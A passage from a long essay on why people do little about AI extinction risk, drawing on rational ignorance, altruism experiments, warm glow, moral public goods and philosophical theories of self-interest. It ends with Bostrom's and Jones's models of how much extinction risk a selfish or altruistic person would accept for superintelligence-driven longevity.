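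The other causes help explain why a country might not introduce the tax. Leigh's example is Covid-19. Outbreaks such as SARS, Ebola and Zika had given governments plenty of warning, but in early 2020 many rich countries were short of protective equipment and tests. The lack of political reward for prevention explains that shortage better than free riding between countries does, because a stock of masks protects the country that owns it.

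Free riding between countries matters more for AI when safety is expensive. If $1 billion buys the 0.1-point reduction, any country with more than 100,000 people who value their lives as highly as Americans do, including Iceland, would gain by paying the whole bill alone. At $400 billion, the country would need about 73 million such people, more than Australia has. Shulman and Thornley consider a price of $1 trillion, which would be too much for the United States alone on their cautious assumptions but worthwhile for a coalition that split the cost.

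Such a coalition would have to be voluntary, because there is no world government to tax countries the way a national government taxes its citizens. Leigh recommends that a country of Australia's size become very good at one part of the work, such as testing AI systems, and cooperate with others on the rest.

### Why learn about the risk at all?

Ruth could also vote for a politician who promises the $3 tax. Suppose her vote has one chance in 10 million of deciding the election, and the tax is certain to follow if her candidate wins. The tax is worth about $10,000 to her, so her vote is worth about a tenth of a cent. An evening spent reading about AI risk is worth even less to her if all she gets from it is a slightly better-informed vote.

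Economists call this rational ignorance. People reasonably choose not to learn something when the effort would outweigh the benefit to them. Leigh argues that this applies to existential risk because one voter has so little influence over it.

Rational ignorance need not lead to bad policy if voters' errors cancel out. In Cato Unbound's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that they don't, because he thinks the evidence shows that voters' mistakes tend in the same direction. He is responding to the argument that if some voters overestimate the benefits of immigration and others underestimate them, the average voter may be right, and politicians will win by following the facts.

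Caplan's explanation is that people enjoy some beliefs more than others, and give up a pleasant belief only when holding it would harm them. Shoppers have to eat the fruit they wrongly thought was ripe, but a voter who is wrong about tariffs gets the same tariffs as everyone else. Caplan calls this rational irrationality. His chapter on it in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* opens with a passage from Descartes, who expected to find more truth in people's reasoning about matters where a mistake would hurt them badly than in a scholar's speculations.

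The LessWrong post *AI risk and the rational voter* (2026) applies Caplan's theory to AI. It answers the common objection that people would notice and stop AI if it really threatened everyone. The post compares people to voters, who know little about policy and respond to a candidate's height or charm. Someone with no special influence over AI can believe anything about the danger without affecting it. Their beliefs will therefore depend on other things, such as whether a belief makes them look clever or unhinged. The mild discomfort of changing their politics, or owning a few shares in Alphabet or Nvidia, can be enough to make them dismiss the risk.

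Nobody has to work this out consciously. People correct many of their mistakes through experience, as a farmer does after planting too early, but a person who is wrong about extinction finds out too late to correct the mistake.

### Ignorance, denial or cheap concern

Rational ignorance predicts that people will know little about AI risk, but not whether they will overestimate or underestimate it. Rational irrationality predicts a bias, though its direction depends on what people like to believe. An investor may enjoy thinking that AI is safe, and someone who dislikes technology companies may enjoy thinking that it is deadly. The theory can therefore explain almost any pattern of opinion after the fact. Its prediction that people should become more accurate when mistakes cost them money is easier to prove wrong. If people had to bet their own money on questions about AI and their answers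 did not become more accurate, that would be evidence against the theory.

A false belief about AI can also harm the person who holds it. *Rational Irrationality* (2024), Pomona College's course notes on Caplan's chapter, points out that the incentives are reversed when people decide what to buy or where to work. A translator who underestimates what AI can do may train for a job that is about to disappear. Someone who wrongly dismisses a 50% chance of extinction within ten years may save too much for a retirement they are unlikely to see. But Ruth's 5% gives her little reason to change her plans. If the theory is right, we should expect people to think more carefully about how AI will affect their jobs than about whether it will cause extinction.

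A third possibility is that people sincerely say the risk is serious but make no large sacrifice to reduce it. Caplan's model allows for this too. In a passage reprinted in SurvivalBlog's *The Editors' Quote of the Day*, he predicts that people will be less selfish as voters than as consumers, and compares voters to diners filling their plates at an all-you-can-eat buffet. Supporting a $500 tax costs a voter almost nothing, because one vote hardly affects whether they will have to pay it, while donating $500 costs the full amount. The model therefore predicts that people will support government action more readily than they will donate. Ruth, who takes the risk seriously and has never donated, fits this pattern better than ignorance or denial.

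The comparison with voting also raises a problem for the explanation. If people do nothing about AI because one person makes so little difference, the same reason should keep them from voting, yet millions vote. The post's answer is that voting makes people feel good about themselves, which economists call expressive voting. Ostrom would add that people follow norms and cooperate when they expect others to, and some vote partly for other people's benefit.

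All these motives could also apply to AI. Suppose Ruth votes in every general election but has never emailed a politician about AI. Sending an email would take her less time than queueing at a polling station, and her chance of affecting the outcome would be tiny in both cases, so the size of her influence can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that elections have a fixed date, her neighbours vote too, and she has thought of voting as a duty since she was 18.

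## How partial altruists behave

Most people are partial altruists. Many vote out of a sense of duty, tip waiters they will never meet again or give blood, but few give away most of their income, as a strict altruist on an accountant's salary would. It is hard to explain why partial altruists do so little about extinction, because even a very small concern for strangers ought to be enough to make them act.

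### What people give to strangers

In a dictator game, an experimenter gives one player some money and lets them share it with an anonymous stranger, who has no say. A strict egoist would keep everything. Players in an early version from 1994 gave away about 22% of the money when they received $5 and 23% when they received $10.

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested whether such gifts are whims or follow from stable preferences. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and a stranger, eight or eleven times each, and varied the price of giving and the number of tokens between rounds. In one round, a student had 40 tokens, each worth 30 cents if kept and 10 cents if passed on. In another, the values were reversed. At the end, the experimenters paid out the money from one randomly chosen round.

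Suppose a student passes 35 tokens when giving is expensive, which leaves her with $1.50 and the stranger with $3.50. When giving is cheap she passes only 5, so she gets $3.50 and the stranger gets $1.50. In each round she could have had the other result with tokens to spare. Her first choice implies that she prefers the result that favours the stranger, and her second implies the opposite, so no stable preference over the two payoffs can explain both. The "GARP" in the title is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which rules out such contradictions, including those that appear only across a chain of several choices.

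Eighteen students contradicted themselves at least once, but only three did so by more than a small amount. More than 98% therefore behaved as if they had consistent preferences about their own money and the stranger's. Random choices usually fail this test. Among simulated students who chose at random, 78% failed the eight-round version and 95% failed the eleven-round version.

The students' preferences varied widely. About 43% of the students followed one of three simple rules exactly, and Andreoni and Miller matched each of the others to the nearest rule. The last two columns show how many of 40 tokens a student following each rule would pass.

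| Rule | Followed exactly | Exact or nearest match | Tokens passed when giving is expensive | Tokens passed when giving is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 23% | 47% | 0 | 0 |
| Make the two payoffs equal | 14% | 30% | 30 | 10 |
| Give to whoever gains more | 6% | 22% | 0 | 40 |

Students who wanted equal payoffs passed fewer tokens when each token did more good, because it took fewer to equalize them. Only the last rule sends money wherever it achieves the most, and only eleven of the 176 students followed it exactly.

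Eckel's review of the experiment (2021), also called *Giving according to GARP*, concludes that people respond to the price of giving much as they respond to other prices. The response was modest, though. When giving became nine times cheaper, the average gift across all the students rose from 8 tokens (20% of their tokens) to 12.8 (32%).

The experiment may overstate how much people care about strangers. Andreoni and Miller mention two studies in which not even the experimenter could tell who had given what, and average gifts were only 9% and 15%. Some players also resent a stranger's good luck. In an extra part of the experiment, 34 students saw fixed divisions of tokens between themselves and a stranger, and chose a value for each token, from zero to ten cents. Eight of them cut the value when the stranger had more tokens, which also reduced their own earnings.

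### Why a little altruism should be enough

If $1 billion would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, a dollar from Ruth buys her fellow Americans $3,400 worth of safety. She should give the dollar if she cares about each of them at least 1/3,400 as much as she cares about herself. The students' gifts imply much more concern than that, because a student who gives a stranger a dollar values it at least as much in the stranger's hands as in her own.

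At Shulman and Thornley's upper price of $400 billion, Ruth's dollar buys other Americans only $4.70 worth of safety, so she would have to care about each of them about a fifth as much as herself to justify spending it. But foreigners would be safer too. If she values their lives at the same $10 million, the dollar buys more than $100 worth of safety worldwide, and caring about each other person a hundredth as much as herself is enough.

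A partial altruist might have a better use for her money than AI safety. If a health charity can save a child's life for $4,000, and a life is valued at $10 million, each dollar she gives it buys about $2,500 worth of life. That could justify giving to the charity instead of to AI safety, but it can't justify giving to neither.

The economist Aaron Edlin and the political scientists Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan have used the same kind of reasoning to explain why people vote. Their paper *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007) starts from a voter who cares a little about other people. Let p be the chance that one vote decides the election, B the average benefit per person if the better candidate wins, N the population, α the weight the voter gives to each other person, and c the cost of voting. Voting is worthwhile when

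p × (B + αNB) > c.

The chance that one vote decides an election falls roughly in proportion to the number of voters, but the number of people who benefit rises with the size of the country. These effects cancel out, so to a partial altruist a vote in a large country can be worth as much as a vote in a small one. A strict egoist gives no weight to other people's benefits (α = 0), so nothing offsets the fall in the chance of deciding the election (p).

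Suppose Ruth has one chance in 10 million of deciding the election, and her candidate would make life better by $100 for each of 340 million Americans. Her vote is worth a thousandth of a cent to her and $3,400 to everyone else, the same as her dollar for AI safety. If voting takes an hour that she values at $10, she should vote if she cares about each other American at least 1/340 as much as she cares about herself. The theory also fits survey evidence that people vote more on the state of the country than on their own finances.

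In *Go Vote!*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, Brian (2008) agrees that it takes some altruism to make voting rational but calls some of the model's assumptions heroic. He also objects that the model does not explain why so many Americans should vote, and looks for a reason that applies in all 50 states. In a state that one party is certain to win, Ruth's chance of deciding a presidential election might be one in a billion. Her vote would then be worth $34 to the country, and she would need a weight of nearly 30%. The model also assumes that Ruth knows which candidate is better, although millions of equally well-meaning people will vote the other way.

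If the model is right about voting, Ruth's behaviour is harder to understand. Giving a dollar would be a smaller sacrifice for her than spending an hour at the polling station and, on these numbers, would do other people just as much good. Yet she votes in every general election and has never given the dollar. She may doubt that it would do $3,400 worth of good, or may never have worked it out. She may also vote for reasons other than influencing the result.

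### Warm glow

A person can care about having given without caring much about what the gift achieves. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, put this into a utility function with three parts:

U = U(x, G, g).

Here x is what the person spends on themselves, G is the total amount of the public good, and g is the person's own gift. The gift counts twice, once as part of G and once by itself. A pure altruist in Andreoni's sense cares only about x and G, even if they care far more about x. Someone who gives purely for the warm glow cares only about x and g, and an impure altruist cares about all three.

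The difference shows up when the government contributes. Suppose Ruth has $1,000 to divide between herself and a food bank, and other people give the food bank H. Her spending and her gift add up to $1,000, so x + g = 1,000. The food bank receives G = g + H. Adding H to both sides of the first equation gives

x + G = 1,000 + H.

If Ruth is a pure altruist, she picks the best division of this total between herself and the food bank. Suppose the government taxes her $50 and gives it to the food bank. Her income falls by $50 and H rises by $50, so the total stays the same, and so does the division she wants. To get it, she cuts her own gift by exactly $50, provided she was giving at least that much. Economists call this crowding out. An impure altruist cuts her gift by less, because she would miss the satisfaction of giving it. Someone who gives only for that satisfaction ignores where the tax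 money goes and cuts back only because she is poorer.

In practice, each dollar of government spending crowds out much less than a dollar of private giving. This could be because donors don't notice the spending, so laboratory tests are more informative. In a test Andreoni published in 1993, students played a public goods game in groups of three. He took two tokens from each player and put them into the common fund, and voluntary contributions fell by about 71% of the amount he took.

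Heidi Crumpler and Philip Grossman removed the altruistic motive in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving* (2008). They promised a charity a fixed sum and reduced their own payment by a dollar for every dollar that a participant gave, so the charity got the same amount whatever the participants did. Participants still gave a fifth of their money on average, and about 57% gave something. Some may have misunderstood the rules. The others must have valued the act of giving, since their gifts did not increase what the charity received.

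One measurement of crowding out cannot show how strong each motive is. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) explain in *Why Do People Give?* that a donor who cares about both the need and the warm glow of giving responds differently depending on how much others give. When others give little, the need is urgent, and she reacts strongly to any change in it. When others already give a lot, the glow is a larger part of her reason for giving, so she cuts her own gift by less if they give more. They measured crowding out at a low and a high level of giving by others, and found less of it at the high level, as the impure altruism model predicts.

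To apply the model to AI risk, let e be the amount of good that one dollar does. An impure altruist gives until the last dollar would be worth the same to her whether she spent it or gave it away:

marginal value of own spending = e × marginal value of the good + marginal glow.

If a charity becomes ten times as effective, the first term on the right becomes ten times as large, but the glow doesn't change. A donor who gives mostly for the glow will pay little attention to estimates of effectiveness, including the figure of $3,400, and will give wherever the glow is strongest. EconPort's *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, lists social pressure, guilt, prestige and friendship among the other things that influence donors. If a colleague is running a marathon for a hospice, all four may influence the people he asks for sponsorship. Hardly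 any of them would influence Ruth to give to an AI safety organisation she has only read about.

A weakness of this explanation is that an economist can add warm glow to account for any gift and leave it out to account for any refusal. *Altruism and morality* (2025) makes this complaint about utility functions in general. The essay also argues that warm glow turns altruism into its opposite, because someone who helps others only when it raises their own utility is still serving themselves. Defenders reply that a utility function describes what people choose, not what they are trying to achieve. But then it can't explain why Ruth gives to one cause and ignores another. The experiments on crowding out are better evidence, since a pure altruist in Crumpler and Grossman's study would have kept the money.

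### Moral public goods

People who don't care about the warm glow of giving may still have a good reason to keep their money. In *Moral public goods*, Christiano (2020) imagines a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, and cares as much about themselves as about all the peasants put together. An extra dollar does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble, but the noble gives each peasant's good only a millionth of the weight they give their own. Giving away a dollar is therefore worth only one cent to the noble, who keeps it. A tax of one dollar on every noble would deliver $1,000 to the peasants, which is worth $10 to each noble. Every noble would therefore vote for the tax, even though none would donate on their own.

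Christiano calls redistribution in this kingdom a moral public good. The nobles get nothing from it, but they all want it, and each would like the others to pay. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) traces the idea back to Milton Friedman and counts preventing existential risk as an example. It adds that people also have selfish reasons to want this, and those reasons are enough to justify the $3 tax. Moral reasons matter more when the people who benefit are abroad or not yet born.

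Suppose each dollar spent on refuges would be worth $1,000 to people in the next century, and Ruth gives them a billionth of the weight she gives herself. If she alone donates a dollar, the benefit to them is worth a ten-thousandth of a cent to her. But if a tax collects a dollar from each of 340 million Americans, the benefit to future people is $340 billion, which is worth $340 to Ruth. So she could refuse to donate and still sincerely support the tax.

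Christiano also uses public goods to explain why people's altruism looks so inconsistent. Suppose Ruth cares only about results and refuses to pay $1 for $3,400 worth of safety. She must then value each other American's welfare at less than 1/3,400 of her own. Suppose the fraction is 1/10,000. With 340 million Americans, she cares 34,000 times as much about all the others together as about herself, and ought to give up her life to save any 10,001 of them. If that seems far too generous, the fraction must be much smaller, and then it is hard to see why she gives anything to anyone. Christiano thinks neither description fits most people, who contribute a small part of their income towards a world without extreme poverty in the same spirit as to a local park, although one contribution barely affects either.

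This explains small donations, but not why partial altruists don't press harder for the tax. Suppose one email to a politician has a one-in-a-billion chance of bringing about the $3 tax. The tax would be worth $3.4 trillion to Americans, so the email is worth $3,400 to them, and someone who gives their interests even 1/500 the weight of her own should be willing to spend ten minutes writing it. If Ruth doesn't, she either hasn't thought of it or doesn't care about results in the way the model assumes. Voters behave similarly on foreign aid. Rich countries have long had a target of giving 0.7% of national income, but most miss it and few of their voters complain.

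Forethought also considers the possibility that people today spend a fixed share of their resources on moral causes, whatever those causes achieve. It points out that people who learn that some charities do enormous good per dollar very rarely give more as a result. In this view, Ruth is like two people, one selfish and one altruistic, who share a bank account and settled long ago how to divide it. Telling her that a dollar does $3,400 worth of good might change where she gives, but not how much. Andreoni and Miller's students fall between this view and the economist's ideal, since they gave more when giving did more good, but not much more.

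A tax forces everyone to contribute. People might try to get the same result by agreement, with each signing a contract to pay $3 if enough others sign. Forethought doubts that this would work for large groups. If the contract requires everyone to sign, one person can block it by refusing. If it requires 90%, each person will hope that the others reach 90% without them, and has a reason to sign only if their signature is likely to make the difference. In Forethought's model, such contracts usually fail in groups of thousands to tens of millions unless the gains are enormous.

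### Wanting to make the difference oneself

Some partial altruists want results that they can trace to themselves. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor called Evie, who has $1,000 to give. She believes that preventing extinction does the most good on average. She also knows that her own $1,000 will almost certainly achieve nothing towards that goal, while a health charity is much more likely to do a modest amount of good with it. Many people in her position choose the health charity and say that they want to avoid risk.

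On the optimistic assumption that $1 billion reduces the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, a $1,000 donation from Ruth has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction. That is a poor bet for her if she can't bear the thought of wasting her money.

Greaves and colleagues argue that Evie has confused two kinds of caution. She might dislike risk in how the world turns out, in which case a threat to everybody is the sort of thing she should worry about, though they note that caution of this kind can also count against trying to prevent extinction. What leads her to the health charity is a dislike of risk in the difference that *she* makes. They show that this can lead a donor to choose something worse for the people she wants to help. In a version of their example, a coin toss decides how many people in a town will survive a flood, and Ruth can fund one of two rescue plans:

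| People who survive | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Ruth funds plan A | 20 | 10 |
| Ruth funds plan B | 10 | 21 |

Plan A saves ten people however the coin lands. Plan B saves nobody on heads and 21 people on tails. If Ruth wants to be sure of making a difference, she will choose A. But without her help, ten people would survive on heads and nobody on tails. So under either plan there is an even chance that only ten people survive, and otherwise 20 survive under A and 21 under B. Someone who cared only about the townspeople would choose B.

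The problem gets worse when several people think this way. Suppose Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does some minor harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked, so if both men choose them, one is certain to succeed and the other to fail, and together they save four lives. Two safe projects would also save four lives, but would do some harm. Each man chooses the safe project because he doesn't want to be the one who saves nobody, so together they do worse than they could have. AI safety may be in a similar position. If a thousand researchers each try a different approach and one approach works, 999 of them will have failed, but it would still be a mistake for all of them to choose work that helps people more reliably, such as nursing.

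People may also avoid a cause because they don't know the odds. Researchers have tested bed nets in controlled trials, while estimates of what AI safety work achieves are largely guesswork. Greaves and colleagues reply that the overall risk of extinction is already very uncertain, and trying to reduce it need not make the future harder to predict. A donor who avoids AI safety work for this reason is therefore avoiding uncertainty about her own effect. Their paper describes a case in which two such donors both choose the option with known odds, although together they could have saved more lives for certain by choosing the other.

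They acknowledge having only anecdotal evidence that such preferences are common. One researcher on existential risk has described giving to a charity that treats tropical diseases, partly to ease a nagging worry that the research might come to nothing. The theory also applies mostly to people who already give carefully. Evie compared the two causes before choosing one, but Ruth has never looked for an AI safety charity.

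Greaves and colleagues suggest that people like Evie may really want a meaningful life, and feel that a sacrifice is wasted if it turns out to change nothing. That desire is understandable, but they doubt it makes sense for someone who thinks a meaningful life means helping others as much as possible, because she would be choosing to help less.

### Whether mixed motives are irrational

Economists usually consider preferences rational if they are consistent, and Andreoni and Miller concluded that altruism is rational by that standard. A person can value a stranger's welfare half as much as their own, a thousandth as much, or not at all, as long as they do so consistently. Philosophers have asked whether some weights are more reasonable than others.

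In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick argued that it is rational for a person to aim at their own greatest happiness, because the distinction between people is real and each person can care about what happens to them in a way that they don't care about what happens to others. He found it just as evident that, from an impartial point of view, nobody's happiness matters more than anybody else's, so it is also rational to aim at the happiness of all. The two principles often agree, since honest people tend to do well, but duty sometimes requires a sacrifice that leaves a person worse off overall. Sidgwick saw no way to settle such conflicts, and believed that practical reason contradicts itself, unless something like a just God rewards people for doing their duty.

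Ruth should keep her dollar if she follows self-interest and donate it if she follows benevolence. On Sidgwick's view, she cannot determine by reason which to follow. By imposing a $3 tax, the government removes the conflict for this one decision, because paying the tax is best for her and for everyone else. Sidgwick hoped that God might remove it for all decisions.

One objection to Sidgwick is that he doesn't allow for degrees of altruism. Ruth would give up a thousandth of a cent's worth of safety to save a stranger's life, but she wouldn't give up her own life to spare him a headache. Nearly everyone would find both choices reasonable, yet neither of Sidgwick's principles recommends both. Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) offers a looser version, in which people have reasons to care about themselves and reasons to care about everyone, and these can be compared only roughly. Often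 Ruth could reasonably act on either, but a large enough benefit to others outweighs a small loss to her. On this view, it would be hard for her to defend refusing to give a dollar that does $3,400 worth of good, but she could reasonably decline to give up her career for AI safety. The view is vague, however, because Parfit doesn't specify how large a benefit to others must be to outweigh a given loss to oneself.

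Parfit's earlier book, *Reasons and Persons* (1984), attacked the idea that rationality means self-interest. Under the self-interest theory, I should give no special weight to the present, because a pain next year will be just as much mine as a pain today, but I may give special weight to myself. Parfit argued that if I may ask why I should sacrifice for other *people*, I may also ask why I should sacrifice now for myself at other *times*. A strict egoist has to explain why only the first question is a good one.

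He compared this with the present-aim theory, on which the rational thing to do is whatever best achieves a person's present aims. Those aims can include other people's welfare, a favourite charity or a clean conscience, so partial altruism can be rational without further justification. If Ruth cares a good deal about her sister, a little about her neighbours and hardly at all about people in the next century, it is rational for her to spend her money accordingly.

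One objection is that the theory permits too much. It implies that if Ruth at 45 didn't care what happens to her at 65, it would be rational for her to throw away her blood-pressure pills. Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He thought this preference plainly irrational, so he favoured a critical version of the theory, which rules out some aims and may require others. Supporters of self-interest can reply that concern for one's whole future is a required aim, and strict altruists can say the same about concern for everyone. The critical theory needs an independent way to decide between them, and philosophers don't agree on one.

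*Where do selfish values come from?*, a LessWrong post, suggests that selfishness may raise as many hard philosophical problems as altruism does. In the discussion below the post, the author imagines an egoist who is about to be copied. Afterwards, one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist hopes that copy will choose the two units, because the egoist will become both copies. But if the copy is also an egoist, it will take the one unit for itself. An egoist would therefore want to stop being one before being copied.

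Ruth isn't at fault under any of these theories simply for having mixed motives, but under the present-aim theory she can still be at fault for what she does. She wants to be alive at 65 and skips her pills anyway, so she is acting against her own aims. Her giving is harder to judge. If she sponsors a colleague's marathon to please him, she gets what she wants. If she does it because she wants as few people as possible to die early, she should at least find out whether the money would save more lives somewhere else.

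## When self-interest favours taking the risk

The calculations so far include only the risk that AI kills Ruth, but AI might also lengthen her life. If advanced AI could cure ageing, a strict egoist might want it built soon, even at a considerable risk of extinction, because they will die anyway without a cure.

### The surgery analogy

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works through this argument in detail. Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to bypass surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison other writers have made. A patient with severe heart disease may die during the operation, but can expect to live only a few more months without it. In this comparison, the disease stands for ageing and everything else that kills people, about 170,000 of them a day.

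In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence works, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old today. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Launching it now gives people a longer expected life than never launching it if

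(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, for example because ageing turned out to be incurable, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom's 97% figure is the level of risk at which, on his assumptions, launching superintelligence stops lengthening expected life compared with never launching. He does not present it as an acceptable risk. He limits the analysis to a person-affecting view, leaves future generations for later work, and warns that the results do not by themselves support any policy. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, though it might be one part of a more plausible view.

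A person-affecting altruist adds up the life expectancy of everyone alive, while an egoist considers only their own. In this model everyone has the same life expectancy and faces the same risk, so the altruist and the egoist reach the same answer.

### How long to wait

People can postpone superintelligence while researchers make it safer, just as a patient can postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. But some people die in the meantime.

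Let p be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be a person's yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the risk after a successful one (1/1,400). Someone who waits another year gets that year of life and a better chance of surviving the launch, which is worth r × p × 1,400 years. But they may die before the launch and miss a future worth (1 − p) × 1,400 years. They should stop waiting when the two sides are equal:

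1 + r × p × 1,400 = m₀ × (1 − p) × 1,400.

Dividing by 1,400 and solving for p gives

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 19%. Starting from a risk of 50%, that takes 9.4 years. The best delay is shorter if safety work is either much faster or much slower. If the risk halves every year, the best delay is only 3.9 years. If it falls by 1% a year, it is best to launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile.

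Bostrom then adds three complications. People may care less about the distant future, so he discounts later years by 3% a year. Life after a successful launch may be better as well as longer, so he makes each year of it worth twice as much. People may also value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. Few, for example, would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. To account for this, Bostrom uses a health economics estimate which implies that doubling the length of a life makes it about 1.7 times as valuable. The table shows the results as these assumptions are added one at a time, with the risk falling by 10% a year.

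| Assumptions | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after success also twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years also worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

In the last row, people would launch when the risk was still 18% or 21%.

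Discounting changes the delays by only a few years, but it has a much larger effect on the choice between now and never. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 of today's years and 40 are worth about 18, so the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 44%. Someone who thinks 80 years of life is nearly enough would accept far less risk. If 1,400 more years were worth only a tenth more to them than 40, they should refuse any risk above 9%.

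Bostrom rejects the idea that a life is like a cup that is full at about 70. He suspects that people who find it plausible are thinking of the illness and loneliness that often come with old age. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that very old people want to live another year, but it doesn't show how much risk they would accept to live another thousand years.

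In a more elaborate version, safety work speeds up once researchers have a finished system to study, and then slows down again. In one scenario, that system is five years away, today's risk is 50%, and safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year until the system is ready. The best plan is to wait another 1.3 years after that, by which time the risk is about 20%. Bostrom summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before using it widely.

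### Higher incomes and longer lives

Before he studied safety spending, Jones asked how much risk people should accept in return for economic growth. In the first model of *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, journal version 2024), AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. To an average American, a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. A 1% risk is therefore as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption for each future year. AI adds 10%, so using it is worth the risk. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer. Once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, the loss equals the gain and society should stop using AI.

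How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of income brings the same gain in satisfaction, and consumption has to rise 55-fold before a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. That takes 40 years, over which the total risk is 33%.

Economists often assume that extra money loses its value faster than logarithmic utility implies. They measure how fast with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. At 2 or more, there is a limit to how much satisfaction any income can bring. With a coefficient of 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. With a coefficient of 3, it should stop when the total risk is 2%. Jones later summarised the cautious results as "2% or less" and explained that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, while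 rich people do lack more years to enjoy what they have.

Even with logarithmic utility, the 33% figure is sensitive to the assumed risk. If using AI carries a 2% risk each year instead of 1%, the loss of 12% exceeds the benefit of 10%, and society shouldn't use it at all. Jones says he made both numbers up as illustrations.

In his second model, the risk comes all at once and AI may also reduce ordinary deaths. If it halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, the acceptable risk rises to 29% with a coefficient of 2 and 26.5% with a coefficient of 3. Most of the increase comes from longer lives. With a 1% death rate and an effective discount rate of 1%, the future is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving the death rate makes it worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth 50 years, so the longer life alone justifies a 25% risk. Higher incomes add only a few points,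 because people already have nearly all the wellbeing that income can provide.

Jones models a planner who adds up everyone's welfare, but an egoist facing the same death rates and using the same discount rate would make the same calculation. His results suggest that a selfish person in a rich country shouldn't accept much risk for higher income, but might for a longer life. Poorer people could reasonably accept more risk for higher income, since extra money is worth more to them.

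### A 25-year-old and an 80-year-old

Bostrom points out that the old and the sick should generally want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy. If a person's risk of dying is 0.05% a year at 25 and doubles every eight years, a 25-year-old has about 53 years left on average, and an 80-year-old has about nine.

If the only choice is to launch superintelligent AI now or never, a 25-year-old and an 80-year-old have nearly the same interests. Launching lengthens the 25-year-old's expected life if the risk is below 96%, and the 80-year-old's if it is below 99%. Their interests differ much more on timing. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula implies that the 25-year-old should wait almost 12 years and the 80-year-old should not wait at all.

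The formula exaggerates how much a young person loses by waiting, because it assumes that their yearly risk of death never changes. It puts the 25-year-old's chance of dying in the coming year at 1 in 53, but the true figure, on these assumptions, is 1 in 2,000. The next table lets the risk of death rise with age and includes Ruth, who is 45. As before, each person cares only about their life expectancy, which is 1,400 years after a successful launch.

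| Risk if launched today | Best delay at 25 | Best delay at 45 | Best delay at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 years | 4 years | None |
| 20% | 21 years | 11 years | None |
| 50% | 25 years | 16 years | 2 years |

An entirely selfish 25-year-old should therefore want a long delay, even at a risk of 5%, provided safety work continues. They can wait until 40 and still have a very good chance of being alive for the launch. The world's median age is a little over 30, so many people are closer to the first column than to the last. The argument for hurrying is strongest for people who are old or ill.

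### Whether AI would deliver long life

An egoist has no reason to take the risk if AI won't extend their life. But under Bostrom's basic assumptions, even a small chance that it will is enough to justify some risk. Suppose that if AI doesn't kill everyone, Ruth has a 1% chance of living another 1,400 years and otherwise lives the 40 she would have had without it. Her expected remaining life if she survives the launch is 53.6 years, so launching AI raises her life expectancy even if the risk of death is as high as 25%. If each extra year is worth less than the one before, as in Bostrom's later models, the highest acceptable risk is about 11%. Some readers will distrust this argument because it uses a remote chance of a huge reward to justify a large risk. Ruth would also have to be among the people who get the life-extending treatment.

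AI may not be the only way to a longer life. Bostrom suggests, for example, that if we became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people could expect to live to see it. Some readers objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics would be a good way to make a longer delay worthwhile. An egoist desperate not to die of old age therefore has reason to support ageing research as well, though few people give it money.

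An egoist might also fear some outcomes more than death. The forum post *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents* mentions the possibility that AI will create a world of immense suffering. Bostrom's calculation counts every failure as a quick death, so it leaves this possibility out.

### Häggström's objections

In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper is too narrow because Bostrom counts only people alive today and considers little except their own wellbeing, although many people also care about what happens after they die. Häggström imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He expects them to reject even 1%.

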